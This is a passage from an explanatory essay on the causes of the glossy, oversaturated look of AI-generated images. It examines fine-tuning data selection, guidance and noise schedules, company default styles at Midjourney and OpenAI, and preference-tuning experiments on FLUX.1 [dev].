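Supervised fine-tuning uses far more strictly selected images. The classic example is Meta's generator Emu (Dai, Hou and colleagues, September 2023). Meta first trained a base model on 1.1 billion captioned images. For fine-tuning, it started with a pool of billions and used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score, to cut it to a few hundred million. Further filters, some using signals such as the number of likes, left 200,000. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the final 2,000.

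The instructions to the annotators closely resemble a description of the glossy look. The desired qualities included "vibrant colors and strong color contrast", angled light that highlights parts of the scene, and an uncluttered background with a sense of depth. Annotators were to avoid dim light and pictures in a single colour. But they were also told that the level of detail on the main subject was extremely important, so the instructions can't easily explain waxy skin.

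To test the result, Dai and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of pictures without the captions and asked which was more visually appealing. On a standard set of 1,600 prompts, the annotators preferred the fine-tuned model 82.9% of the time and the base model 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. The fine-tuned model also did better when annotators judged which picture better matched the caption.

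The base model won 24.8% of comparisons against SDXL, a leading open model of the time. It won 60.3% after fine-tuning on 100 images and 67.0% after fine-tuning on 2,000, so the first 100 images produced 84% of the gain. A hundred images can hardly teach a network how light falls on a face. Dai and colleagues think the base model could already make pictures like the ones used for fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mostly restricted it to them. They trained for up to 15,000 steps with 64 images in each, so the network was trained on each of the 2,000 images up to 480 times. They stopped there because longer training reduced the range of things the model could draw.

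In the same stage, Dai and colleagues also raised noise offset, a setting they say helps the model produce high contrast, from 0.02 to 0.1. Some of the new contrast may have come from this setting instead of the photographs.

### Generated pictures in the training set

Pictures collected from the web now include many made by image generators. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that in experiments with its open generator, a small fraction of such pictures in the training data was enough to give the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model learned faster at first but settled early on a narrow style, and later fine-tuning couldn't make it as realistic as a model trained without them. Meituan therefore built a detector and removed generated pictures from the pretraining data.

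Lee and colleagues did the same for Krea 2 and give a similar reason. They found that even a small proportion of generated images biases the output, because such images are easier to learn. This may be because generated images contain less irregular detail, such as pores and film grain, which would let a network reduce its error quickly by learning smooth surfaces. Lee and colleagues cite Meituan's report but present the finding as their own experience. Neither company reports the proportion that causes the bias or a measurement of the texture.

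Drawings in the training data can have a related effect. Meituan found that too many illustrations, cartoons and anime pictures early in pretraining taught the model simplified patterns and made its photographic images worse. Meituan limited them to about 0.5% of the pretraining data at first and later raised the share to 2.5%.

Meituan also let some generated pictures back in for supervised fine-tuning, mixing real photographs with generated ones that people had checked by hand for distortions and an unreal look. According to the report, the consistent style of these generated pictures is valuable because it moves the model quickly towards what people prefer. But this consistency also narrows the range of styles.

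One generator's style can influence another even when none of its pictures are in the training set. In *Playground v2.5*, Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) describe a model from the image-generation company Playground. To track the model's progress during pretraining and later tuning, they collected 30,000 pictures made with Midjourney 5.2, kept the ones with high aesthetic scores, and measured how closely their own model's output resembled them statistically. They treated a closer match as higher aesthetic quality. A developer who picks model versions this way will tend to pick those whose pictures look like Midjourney's.

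Generated pictures in training data can spread the glossy look and sustain it, but the first generators to have the look must have got it from something else. If they got it from preference tuning, a new model trained on their pictures inherits the effects of that tuning, even if its own developers never collected any preferences.

### How guidance adds colour and contrast

Guidance has nothing to do with what anyone likes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it as a way to trade variety for image quality. During training, developers leave out the caption for some of the images, so the network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the program makes both predictions and combines them:

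ε̂ = ε_uncond + w(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

Here ε_cond is the noise predicted with the prompt, ε_uncond is the noise predicted without it, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt. At higher values the result moves past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt.

Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished picture, and the same formula applies to these estimates. Suppose the network estimates the red value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, guidance gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is out of range and clips to 1. If the prompt leaves the green estimate at 0.5 and lowers the blue one from 0.5 to 0.45, the guided colour is 1 red, 0.5 green and 0.125 blue. Guidance has turned the dull beige estimated with the prompt into a strong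 orange, raising its saturation from 25% to 88%.

Clipping can also erase texture. If the neighbouring pixel has a red estimate of 0.57 with the prompt, guidance gives 1.025, which also clips to 1. The small difference between the two pixels disappears, which might help explain shiny patches on skin. The example exaggerates the effect, because real sampling takes many steps and later steps can correct some of the error. Most current generators also work on a compressed version of the image, so guidance affects pixel values less directly.

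Guidance can also change the content of a picture. In diffusion theory, the difference between the two predictions points towards images that make the prompt easier to guess. Guidance therefore roughly multiplies the probability of each image x by p(c|x)^(w−1), where p(c|x) is the probability that the image has the caption c. This has the same form as the factor exp(r/λ) in preference tuning, with log p(c|x) in place of the reward r and 1/(w − 1) in place of λ.

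Suppose a glossy picture of a woman is 1.2 times as likely as a plain one to carry the caption "portrait of a woman", because photographers use the word "portrait" more than people with phones do. At w = 7.5, guidance would multiply the odds of gloss by 1.2^6.5, or about 3.3. If 20% of the unguided pictures were glossy, about 45% of the guided ones would be. Real samplers follow this rule only approximately, but the example shows how guidance could turn a mild association in the captions into a large increase in glossy pictures.

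The paper on Google's Imagen, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), traced the colour problem to strong guidance, which pushed pixel estimates outside the valid range of −1 to 1. Clipping them at every step prevented blank images but still gave oversaturated pictures with less detail. Imagen instead used dynamic thresholding, which sets a limit, s, based on the largest values. If s is greater than 1, all values are clipped to the range from −s to s and then divided by s. With s = 1.5, values of 1.5 and 1.2 become 1 and 0.8, whereas ordinary clipping would turn both into 1. The paper reports that this method made images much more photorealistic, especially at very high guidance scales.

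Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, object that dynamic thresholding doesn't carry over directly to generators that work on compressed images, and that it tends to lose detail. They split the change that guidance makes at each step into two parts. One part is parallel to the network's current estimate D of the picture, which means it only scales the estimate up. If Δ∥ is that part, then

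D + (w − 1)Δ∥ = [1 + (w − 1)‖Δ∥‖/‖D‖] · D

when the two point the same way. If Δ∥ is 5% as long as D and w = 7.5, every value grows by about a third in a single step, much like turning up the contrast on a television. The other part, at right angles to D, changes what the picture contains. When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part, quality hardly improved and saturation rose. With only the other part, quality improved without the strong colour.

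Their full method shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each change and discourages repeating earlier changes. They measured saturation as the average over all pixels, and contrast as the spread of grey values. For SDXL at w = 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 at w = 10, saturation fell from 0.36 to 0.27 and contrast from 0.27 to 0.22. Both conditions used the same networks, so the difference came from sampling alone. These values of w are higher than most people use, and the effect at ordinary settings would be smaller.

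Sadat and colleagues credit most of the colour improvement to shrinking the parallel part, but the evidence from one of their own tests is more mixed. With a smaller model, EDM2-S, saturation was 0.46 under ordinary guidance and 0.33 under the full method. Without the correction to the parallel part, it was 0.37, so the other two changes had already removed most of the excess.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that autoguidance also oversaturates images once the scale passes about 2. In autoguidance, the program moves away from a weaker model's prediction instead of the prediction without a prompt. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the size of the change, and removing it allowed scales of 2.5 to 3. Oversaturation therefore seems to follow from pushing past a model's own prediction, whatever the program pushes away from.

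Users can usually lower the guidance scale, but some models have guidance built in. In guidance distillation, developers train a copy of the network to produce the combined prediction directly, so that it runs once per step instead of twice. FLUX.1 [dev], which was trained this way, accepts a guidance value as an input but no longer makes the separate predictions that the formula combines. Corrections that adjust the difference between those predictions therefore cannot be applied, and any excess colour or contrast that the copy learned is part of its ordinary output.

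### Noise schedules and vivid colour

Li and colleagues write that models of the Stable Diffusion type had struggled to produce vivid colour and high contrast since version 1.5, and that SDXL couldn't make a purely black or white image. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LAION's filter made generators colourful, because the first Stable Diffusion was trained on images that had passed that filter.

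The cause was the noise schedule, which sets how much noise is added to training images at each step. The noisiest step should leave nothing of the original image, but in Stable Diffusion it left a faint trace, including some information about the image's overall brightness. The network learned to rely on that information. New pictures start from pure noise, which is neither bright nor dark on average, so they tend towards medium brightness.

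Noise offset, the setting that Meta raised for Emu, is a partial fix. It shifts the noise across the whole image up or down by a random amount, which forces the network to learn overall brightness. Playground had used it in its previous model, but for v2.5 Li and colleagues retrained from scratch with a noise schedule that leaves almost no trace of the image at the noisiest stage. The new model produced much more vivid colour.

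In comparisons on Playground's website, where at least seven people judged each pair, users favoured v2.5 over SDXL by 4.8 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 for the previous model. These figures don't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned v2.5 on images selected through user ratings. They list lighting, colour, saturation and depth of field among the improvements from that stage.

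A better noise schedule lets a model match the full range of colour in its training data. It doesn't by itself push colour beyond that range, but it removes a limit on how much vivid data and strong guidance can affect the image.

Li and colleagues also mention that SDXL's developers gave the network extra information about image size during training so that it could handle pictures of different shapes, and that this taught the model to put the subject in the middle.

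### Prompts that add the style

A prompt rewriter has to fill in the details the user leaves out, which can include the light, the lens and the mood. Meituan, which built a rewriter into its generator, used the most detailed of its four caption types for 65% of training examples.

To train Krea 2's rewriter, Lee and colleagues had a language model turn long captions into short, casual requests, so that the rewriter could learn to expand short requests into long captions. They included extra examples of visually rich and artistic pictures. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that led to better images. To keep the rewriter from settling into one style, they also rewarded variety among the pictures made from the same prompt. When they tried to phase this reward out, the variety quickly disappeared.

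Users also ask for polish in their prompts. The sample prompts in Li and colleagues' paper include phrases such as "trending on artstation, sharp focus, studio photo, intricate details" (ArtStation is a portfolio site for digital artists). A rewriter trained on prompts like these would learn to add such phrases to everyone's prompts. A developer can check how much of the look comes from rewriting by sending the image model the same short prompts with the rewriter on and off.

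### Preferences that enter by another route

Some of these causes also involve human preferences. LAION's predictor estimates how much people like an image, so a developer who filters with it selects images by a preference score. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, points out that developers rely on such judgments both when they filter the training images and when they evaluate test images during training. Meta and Playground also selected on preferences, using likes and ratings respectively, though neither method is preference tuning.

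Selection of this kind could in principle go too far, just as tuning can. Keeping only a fraction a of the images moves the data away from the original mix by a KL divergence of log(1/a). Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence. By that measure, LAION's cut-off at 5 gives a distance of about 1.2, its cut-off at 6.5 gives about 2.9, and Emu's selection of 2,000 images from at least a billion gives 3.6 or more. To find out whether a filter is so strict that higher scores no longer mean better pictures, researchers would have to train models at several cut-offs and ask people to judge the results. Filtering is safer than reinforcement learning in one respect, because it only selects from existing images, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a generator to produce new kinds of image that exploit a scorer's errors.

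Guidance is different because its formula contains no rating or score of attractiveness. But developers choose the scale w, and they accept strong guidance because the pictures look better and match the prompt more closely, so taste can still affect how strong the effect is. The measurements cover only colour and contrast, so they don't show that guidance causes waxy skin or blurred backgrounds. It also isn't obvious why guidance would make GPT-Image-1 tint so many different scenes the same yellow.

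Krea 2 provides more direct evidence that part of the look can appear before training on preferences. Lee and colleagues excluded generated images from pretraining and used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures. Even so, they report that high saturation and texture problems were common in early versions of the model, before supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on hand-picked images reduced these problems, which suggests that human selection doesn't always add gloss. They don't say how strong the guidance was when they generated the early pictures, so the saturation could have come from the data, from sampling or from both.

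## The view that users like the look and companies choose to supply it

The glossy look may also be a product decision. A company that knows its customers like strong colour and dramatic light can make them the default. Midjourney and OpenAI have both offered settings that make pictures plainer, but made the more dramatic style the default. The history of those settings shows fairly clearly that the companies chose a strong style, but it is harder to establish whether users wanted it.

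### Midjourney's default style

Midjourney had a deliberate style from the start. In a 2022 interview with The Verge, its founder David Holz said the company didn't want its pictures to look like photographs. 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder Talked about Its Art Style, Copyright & What AI Is* quotes him as saying that a realistic version might come one day but shouldn't be the default. Holz called the style "whimsical and abstract and weird".

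Midjourney had firm views about style, but some features of its default look were accidents. The generator used a lot of blue and orange, and it kept drawing the same woman, whom users named "Miss Journey", and a man with a square, imposing face. Holz said the developers didn't know why the woman's face kept appearing.

Midjourney moved towards plain photographs in March 2023 with version 5, which could produce convincing ones and took prompts literally. Seven weeks later the company released version 5.1 and made it the default the next day. The announcement, quoted in *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023), described the new version as "more opinionated (like V4)" and "MUCH easier to use with short prompts". An opinionated generator makes strong choices about whatever the prompt leaves open.

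Willison gave both versions the prompt "pelicans having a tea party". Version 5 produced realistic birds standing outdoors near a tea service. Version 5.1 put them in formal tea rooms, gave several of them little hands to hold the tea, and made the pictures look more like illustrations. Willison thought 5.1 did better with this "admittedly vague and silly" prompt.

Andrei Kovalev, a portrait photographer who runs a library of Midjourney styles, was more enthusiastic. In Midlibrary's *In-Depth Look at Midjourney V5.1*, he calls the return of the strong style the most exciting improvement and describes details as sharper and higher in contrast. But version 5.1 was also more coherent than version 5, so people may have preferred it for that reason rather than for its style. A strong style also isn't always glossy. Willison's pelicans were whimsical, and Kovalev praised the realistic skin texture.

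Midjourney version 5.1 allows a better comparison because it added a raw mode for "expert users" who wanted a less opinionated model. Kovalev ran the same prompts through version 5, version 5.1 in raw mode and version 5.1 with its default style. Raw mode gave pictures close to version 5's, and Kovalev thought both were less impressive than the default. This is one enthusiast's opinion, but the test compares two styles within the same version.

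Midjourney later said more bluntly, in its 2024 documentation page *Style*, that raw pictures have "less automatic beautification applied" and can match a requested style more accurately. One of the page's examples is a child's crayon drawing of a cat, which beautification could easily spoil. The page also describes raw as "an alternative model", so Midjourney had a plainer generator available but gave users the beautified one by default.

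The current documentation has softer wording. Midjourney's *Raw* describes the standard mode as adding the company's "own creative touch" and raw mode as switching off an "auto-pilot". With simple prompts, raw pictures are often more realistic and more like photographs. A second setting, stylize, controls how strongly Midjourney applies its style, from 0 to 1000 with a default of 100. Midjourney's *V8 Alpha*, the March 2026 post about the unfinished version 8, recommended raw mode for photographs or a "plain" look and urged users to try personalization with stylize at 1000.

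### Ratings and personalization

These settings show that Midjourney chose a strong default, but not how it decided what the default should look like. User choices are one likely source. Fan (2023), an outsider, guessed that Midjourney trained on which pictures users enlarge. Fan also described a cycle in which more users provide better training data, and the better model attracts more users. Nothing Midjourney has announced about version 8 confirms the guess about enlarging.

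Midjourney has confirmed that it uses ratings. During the version 8 test, it asked people to mark their pictures with "I like this image" or "I don't like this image", and it thanked them for earlier "rating parties". In *V8.1 Updates*, it told users that their ratings were helping to improve version 8.2. Midjourney doesn't specify in its posts whether it used the ratings to train a reward model, select images for fine-tuning or choose between candidate versions.

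If ratings did shape the default, this explanation overlaps with the one about preference tuning, because tuning is how the company carries out its decision to please users. The two then differ only on whether the result still pleases them.

Personalization should reduce the need for one style that suits everyone. Midjourney's Version 7, released in April 2025, was the first to have it on by default. The Decoder reported that users had to pick one picture from each of 200 random pairs before they could use the model, and that the system ignored the prompts behind the pictures. If a user picks the more dramatic picture because drama suits that particular subject, the choice still counts towards their general taste.

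Two hundred choices are enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one. If every pair differed only in gloss, someone who chose the glossier picture 55% of the time would pick about 110 glossy pictures, but someone with no preference would pick 110 or more about 9% of the time. Real pairs also differ in subject, colour and composition, which makes a slight preference for gloss even harder to detect. More ratings would help in principle, though Gwern, a writer who rated many Midjourney images, felt that ratings beyond about 400 had brought little benefit. For slight preferences, a personalized model may still have to rely mostly on what users have in common.

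Midjourney adjusted its default look in the version 8 releases in response to users, but it's unclear what users had asked for. Geeky Gadgets reported complaints that the first test version looked flat and took prompts too literally, whereas a prompting guide later described the same version as "hyper-polished". In April 2026 Midjourney's *V8.1 Alpha* promised a "familiar aesthetic in the spirit of V7". Prompt FAQs' *v8.1... 😍😍* (2026), a set of user notes from the same day, describes version 8.1 as favouring aesthetics "at a small cost" to how well it follows the prompt, which is the trade a deliberate house style requires.

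Midjourney may have wanted to keep its look consistent as much as to keep it glossy. Many customers save style references (codes) and moodboards (collections of pictures) to steer the generator towards a particular look, and a new default could make the old codes produce different results. In its version 8.1 announcement, Midjourney promised that style references and moodboards were now "super stable". Long-standing customers are also a poor sample of the public, because many presumably joined for the style.

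Midjourney announced its current model in July in *Version 8.2*, promising pictures that are "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". This is advertising, but "edgy and fresh" suggests the company thought some users were tired of the familiar polish. In September it began testing previews that show a user's prompt in many styles before the user generates anything, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026). If the previews become a standard feature, the default look will matter less.

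### OpenAI's "vivid" and "natural" settings

OpenAI gave developers a similar choice with DALL·E 3, an image model it began selling to them in November 2023. Its style setting could be "vivid" or "natural". OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* explains that "vivid" makes the model lean towards "hyper-real and dramatic images", while "natural" gives less hyper-real ones. OpenAI's *Create image* lists vivid as the default.

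OpenAI evidently knew that the model could produce more natural pictures, and it made the dramatic style the default for developers who didn't choose one. This makes it hard to explain all the drama in DALL·E 3's pictures as an oversight. But OpenAI's descriptions don't give a reason for the default or any figures on what users preferred. They also don't explain how the setting worked; OpenAI could have trained the model to respond to it or simply added words to the prompt.

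Only DALL·E 3 supports the setting, according to OpenAI's current developer reference. The yellow cast of GPT-Image-1, a later model, therefore can't have come from developers leaving the setting on vivid. Anyone who wants a plainer picture from the later GPT image models has to ask for it in the prompt.

### A taste older than image generators

People preferred photographs with slightly heightened colour before image generators existed. In *Chroma Variations and Perceived Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (1997), the vision researchers Fedorovskaya, de Ridder and Blommaert raised or lowered the chroma, or colour strength, of digitised photographs of natural scenes while keeping hue and lightness the same. Viewers gave the highest quality ratings to pictures slightly more colourful than the originals, and lower ratings when the colour became stronger still. The pictures they thought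 looked most natural were somewhat less colourful than the ones they rated best.

The experiment supports part of the case for a glossy default. People can prefer a picture even when they notice that it looks less natural, so a user who calls an image artificial may still like it better. But this preference has a limit, and the experiment tested only colour.

In *California Forever or, the Aesthetics of AI images*, Varnelis (2024) compares generated pictures with high-dynamic-range (HDR) photography, which shows detail in both the brightest and darkest parts of a scene when the range of brightness is too wide for a camera sensor. HDR became popular with amateurs, whose pictures often had dark skies, unnatural colours and too much detail in the shadows. Varnelis thinks they valued it partly because it displayed technical skill.

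Varnelis reports that users of early generators asked for similar effects. Guides told them to add words such as "HDR", "8K" and "cinematic" to their prompts, and in mid-2022 many people added the name of Greg Rutkowski, a commercial fantasy artist. Asking for an effect in a prompt is better evidence of demand than leaving a default unchanged. But many people were copying advice on getting better pictures in general. Someone who added "8K" may have wanted only fewer mistakes and got stronger colour as well. Varnelis notes that it was unclear what effect Rutkowski's name had.

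People have also paid for pictures like these. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and gardens, was the most frequent artist in a sample of LAION-Aesthetics images that the writer Andy Baio examined. Varnelis writes that Kinkade's company sold reproductions through about 350 franchise galleries in the United States and 4,500 independent ones worldwide. People who hang a picture at home see it for years, so these sales are better evidence of lasting taste than quick ratings are. They show that the style had a large market, but not that most people wanted it.

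HDR photographs and Kinkade's paintings have the strong colour and dramatic light of the glossy look, but not its waxy skin. Amateur HDR usually exaggerates texture. Retouched advertising is a closer precedent, because retouchers remove pores, wrinkles and stray hairs from faces. But advertisers buy that retouching to sell things, and a viewer who responds well to perfect skin on a poster may not want it in a picture of a friend.

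In *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Goree (2025) found signs of another popular taste in Midjourney's compositions. Goree used a research collection of generated images, averaged many pictures pixel by pixel, and increased the contrast of the result. The top third of the Midjourney average was blue around the edges. Goree takes this as a sign of the rule of thirds, a way of dividing the frame that beginning photographers learn. The pattern didn't appear in the averages for two other generators, Stable Diffusion and BigGAN, or for real photographs from the ImageNet collection.

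The difference from Stable Diffusion suggests that Midjourney did something of its own to produce tidy compositions. It might have selected different training images or tuned the model differently, but the averages don't show which. Goree argues that the sleek surfaces are less deliberate, because a diffusion model learns to remove noise and removes small imperfections in texture too. In one analysis, Midjourney's pictures contained much less fine detail than real photographs. If Goree is right, a company could choose the composition and colour of its default style but would get the smoothness whether it wanted it or not.

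These old tastes can also affect a generator without any decision by the company that sells it. People share and buy the pictures they like, so those pictures become common on the web, and developers train on them. The glossy look would then result from demand for pictures in general, not for generated ones. So the popularity of glossy pictures on the web doesn't show whether companies chose the look or inherited it from their training data.

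### Why a company would choose a strong default

Novices specify little in their prompts, so the service has to choose most of the style for them. A plain result may look like a failure to someone who wants to see what the technology can do. Goree argues that avoiding the usual look takes skill, because users need to know what they want and have the words to describe it.

Midjourney's announcements fit this reasoning. The company advertised version 5.1 as easier to use with short prompts, and The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* described it as an easy mode. Raw mode was for experts. The company evidently expected beginners to want more of its style than skilled users did.

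Holz has also described Midjourney as mainly for private enjoyment. In an interview quoted in Digital Camera World's *Midjourney founder basically admits to copyright breaching and artists are angry*, he said that "we would rather make beautiful things than ugly things" and that most of the pictures weren't used professionally or even shared. Someone who looks at a picture briefly for pleasure may care mostly about its immediate appeal. If so, the preferences of raters and users would differ less at Midjourney than at a company whose customers need a believable photograph for a news story.

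A single default style can give every user a look that only a small majority prefers. If 55% of users prefer glossy pictures and 45% prefer plain ones, a company that must choose one style will please more people by giving everyone gloss. This is the same pattern as amplified preference, but it comes from a product decision rather than training. The choice may still be bad if the minority cares much more about the style than the majority does.

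Public leaderboards add to the incentive. On Arena, the best-known leaderboard, visitors see pictures from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine the ranking, and companies advertise their results, as in Microsoft AI's June 2026 announcement, *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*.

Even a slight preference for gloss is worth something in such a ranking. Leaderboards commonly use a scale borrowed from chess, on which the difference D between two models relates to the share of votes p that the higher one wins:

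D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If two models are otherwise equal and voters choose the glossier one 55% of the time, the glossier model ends up about 35 points ahead on the leaderboard. At 60%, the lead is about 70 points. A developer could gain as much by fixing badly drawn hands or misspelled text, but changing the style may be easier. Developers have this incentive even if voters would not choose the same picture for their own use. Leaderboards also have their own biases.

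None of this proves that a particular company made its pictures glossy to rank higher on a leaderboard or attract beginners. Midjourney's strong style also predates version 5.1 and the current rankings. The incentives mainly explain why a company that noticed the look might have been slow to remove it.

### How much the defaults reveal about demand

The fact that users keep a glossy default is weak evidence that they like it, because many people never change a setting and some don't know that it exists. Suppose 55% of users prefer gloss, 45% prefer plain pictures, and only one person in ten changes a default they dislike. Then 4.5% of users would switch away from a glossy default and 5.5% from a plain one. The company would see about 95% of people using whichever default it chose, even though opinion is almost evenly divided.

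A fairer test would randomly give new users either a glossy default or a less glossy one, then compare how often they download pictures, switch styles and renew their subscriptions. The test would need to run for months, because a glossy default might do better in the first week but worse after three months, when the pictures have started to look alike. Comparing Midjourney versions can't isolate the effect of the style, because the company improved other things at the same time and announced the new style in advance.

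Continued subscriptions are somewhat better evidence that users like the look than an unchanged setting is, since users have to pay for them. They show that Midjourney's style doesn't repel most of its customers. But people may pay for the detail, the speed or the range of subjects and put up with the default look. Those who dislike it may already have left, or may use raw mode every day.

The experiment on natural scenes suggests a different weakness in the argument, which is that a company could be right that people like extra colour and still add too much. Suppose people's liking peaks when colour is 15% stronger than in the original scene and falls off equally on both sides. They would then like a picture with 30% stronger colour only as much as the original, and one with 60% stronger colour less than the original.

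A reward model can miss this peak if its training pictures don't include enough examples beyond it. If raters only compare pictures with between zero and 15% extra colour, the more colourful picture tends to win, and the simplest rule that fits their choices is that more colour is always better. A scorer that adds up weighted features, as LAION's does, has particular trouble learning a peak unless the features already measure when colour is excessive. A larger network could learn one, but only if raters had seen oversaturated pictures and rejected them.

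In that case the company would have started from a real preference and ended with pictures that its customers like less. Both its decision to supply gloss and its overoptimization of the score would help explain the look. Comparing the default only with the plain original might not reveal the mistake, because customers would still prefer 25% extra colour to none, even though they would like 15% better. The company would have to test several strengths of the effect, including some well beyond the one it intended to sell.

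## What happens when a generator is trained against preference scores

If preference scores push generators towards gloss, tuning an open generator against a public scorer should produce the glossy look. Researchers can test this by asking people to judge the generator's pictures from before and after the tuning. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this kind. The researchers, mainly at Tencent, tuned FLUX.1 [dev].

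### Tuning FLUX.1 [dev] against HPSv2.1

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX with five methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the scorer. Two existing methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, calculate how small changes to a picture would change its score and adjust the generator accordingly. A third, DanceGRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The team developed the other two, Direct-Align and SRPO, and SRPO also changes how the score is calculated.

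Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators for each. They graded the pictures as excellent, good, pass or fail, and the percentages below are the shares graded excellent.

| Version of FLUX.1 [dev] | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
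| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Training with DanceGRPO raised the score but lowered the ratings, as expected from overoptimization. Shen and colleagues describe excessive glossiness and bright edges in some of the pictures. The DanceGRPO version also scored better on PickScore, ImageReward, an aesthetic predictor and a measure of visible image damage, so a developer who checked it with any of these would have concluded that the pictures had improved.

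The drops are small, though. If the five annotators for each prompt always agreed, the study would contain only 500 independent judgments per version, and the drop in realism from 8.2% to 5.3% would be about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. If the annotators' judgments were completely independent, the drop would be about 4 standard errors. The actual figure is somewhere between the two. ReFL and Direct-Align show similar drops, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

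DRaFT-LV is harder to explain because it raised the score almost as much as DanceGRPO but left realism unchanged. Direct-Align raised the score least and still reduced realism, so a bigger gain in score didn't mean a bigger loss of realism in this experiment.

The grading instructions told annotators to mark pictures down on realism for "oily surface or over-saturated colors", abnormal highlights and overly simple textures. The grades therefore show that the tuned pictures looked glossier to trained observers, but not that people without these instructions would mind. Annotators also gave no separate overall preference. A picture counted as excellent overall only if it was excellent on every criterion, so the overall figures partly repeat the realism figures. The aesthetic grades are more independent because their instructions don't mention oily surfaces. Under DanceGRPO, they fell by only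 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

### How SRPO's relative reward works

HPSv2.1, like CLIP, turns a picture into a list of numbers, f, and the prompt into another list, C. It bases its score on f·C, the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. A picture feature that matches many prompts will raise the score for almost any prompt.

SRPO scores each picture twice. One version of the prompt includes words for a wanted quality, such as realism, and the other includes words for an unwanted one. Calling the two text lists C₁ and C₂, the reward is the difference:

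r = f·C₁ − f·C₂ = f·(C₁ − C₂)

Suppose a plain portrait scores 0.28 with the wanted words in the prompt and 0.26 with the unwanted ones, while a glossy portrait scores 0.30 and 0.31. Ordinary tuning against the first score favours the glossy portrait. SRPO subtracts the second score from the first, which gives a relative reward of +0.02 for the plain portrait and −0.01 for the glossy one, so it favours the plain one. If the scorer gives both portraits the same bonus for red tones whichever words are in the prompt, the subtraction removes it, but a bias that depends on the words would remain.

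Shen and colleagues also used this idea to measure their results by comparing HPSv2.1 scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". DanceGRPO reduced the advantage of "Realistic photo" from 0.463 to 0.414, and SRPO increased it to 0.505. The comparison therefore showed that DanceGRPO had moved the pictures towards computer graphics, even though their ordinary HPSv2.1 score went up.

Direct-Align and SRPO adjust the generator similarly, so the jump in realism from 5.9% to 38.9% comes mostly from the new reward. Tuning with a preference scorer evidently doesn't have to produce gloss. But SRPO explicitly rewarded realism, which the annotators then graded, so the improvement may not have come from cancelling the scorer's biases. In a further test on 200 photographic prompts, adding realism words to FLUX's prompts didn't close the gap.

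SRPO needed only ten minutes of training on 32 GPUs, so FLUX could presumably make plainer pictures already, as Meta's researchers thought their base model could before fine-tuning. The annotators also rated far more of SRPO's pictures excellent for aesthetics, so these annotators, at least, did not find realism less attractive than gloss.

A diffusion model settles a picture's layout early in sampling and its texture and colour late. To test which stage gives rise to gloss, Shen and colleagues used PickScore to train three versions of FLUX, one on the early steps, one on the late steps and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators picked which of the three pictures was worst for being too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They picked the late-step version most often. This fits the idea that a scorer's biases mainly affect the surface of a picture, but it doesn't fit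 the DRaFT-LV result, since DRaFT-LV also trains only on late steps.

### What DanceGRPO's developers reported

Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival to DanceGRPO, but DanceGRPO's own developers at ByteDance had described the same problem. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on HPSv2.1 alone tend to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures. During 300 rounds of training, FLUX's pictures became brighter and more detailed, and different random starts began to produce similar pictures.

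To counter this, they added a second reward, CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt. With HPSv2.1 alone, FLUX's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its result on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. With both rewards, GenEval rose to 0.687 and the pictures looked more natural than the oily ones from HPSv2.1 alone, even though the HPSv2.1 score reached only 0.343.

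Xue and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model because it seemed to make little difference. This is equivalent to setting λ to zero in the formula for amplified preference, so only stopping training limits how far a slight preference for gloss is amplified.

Their FLUX gained 0.068 on HPSv2.1 alone, about eight times as much as the DanceGRPO version in Shen's comparison. The two teams' scores aren't fully comparable, since even their figures for untuned FLUX differ. But Shen's version was apparently tuned much more lightly, and it still lost realism. A slight preference for gloss would not by itself explain such an early loss. The scorer may exaggerate how much people like gloss, or FLUX may have had few other flaws left to fix.

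### The colours that different scorers favour

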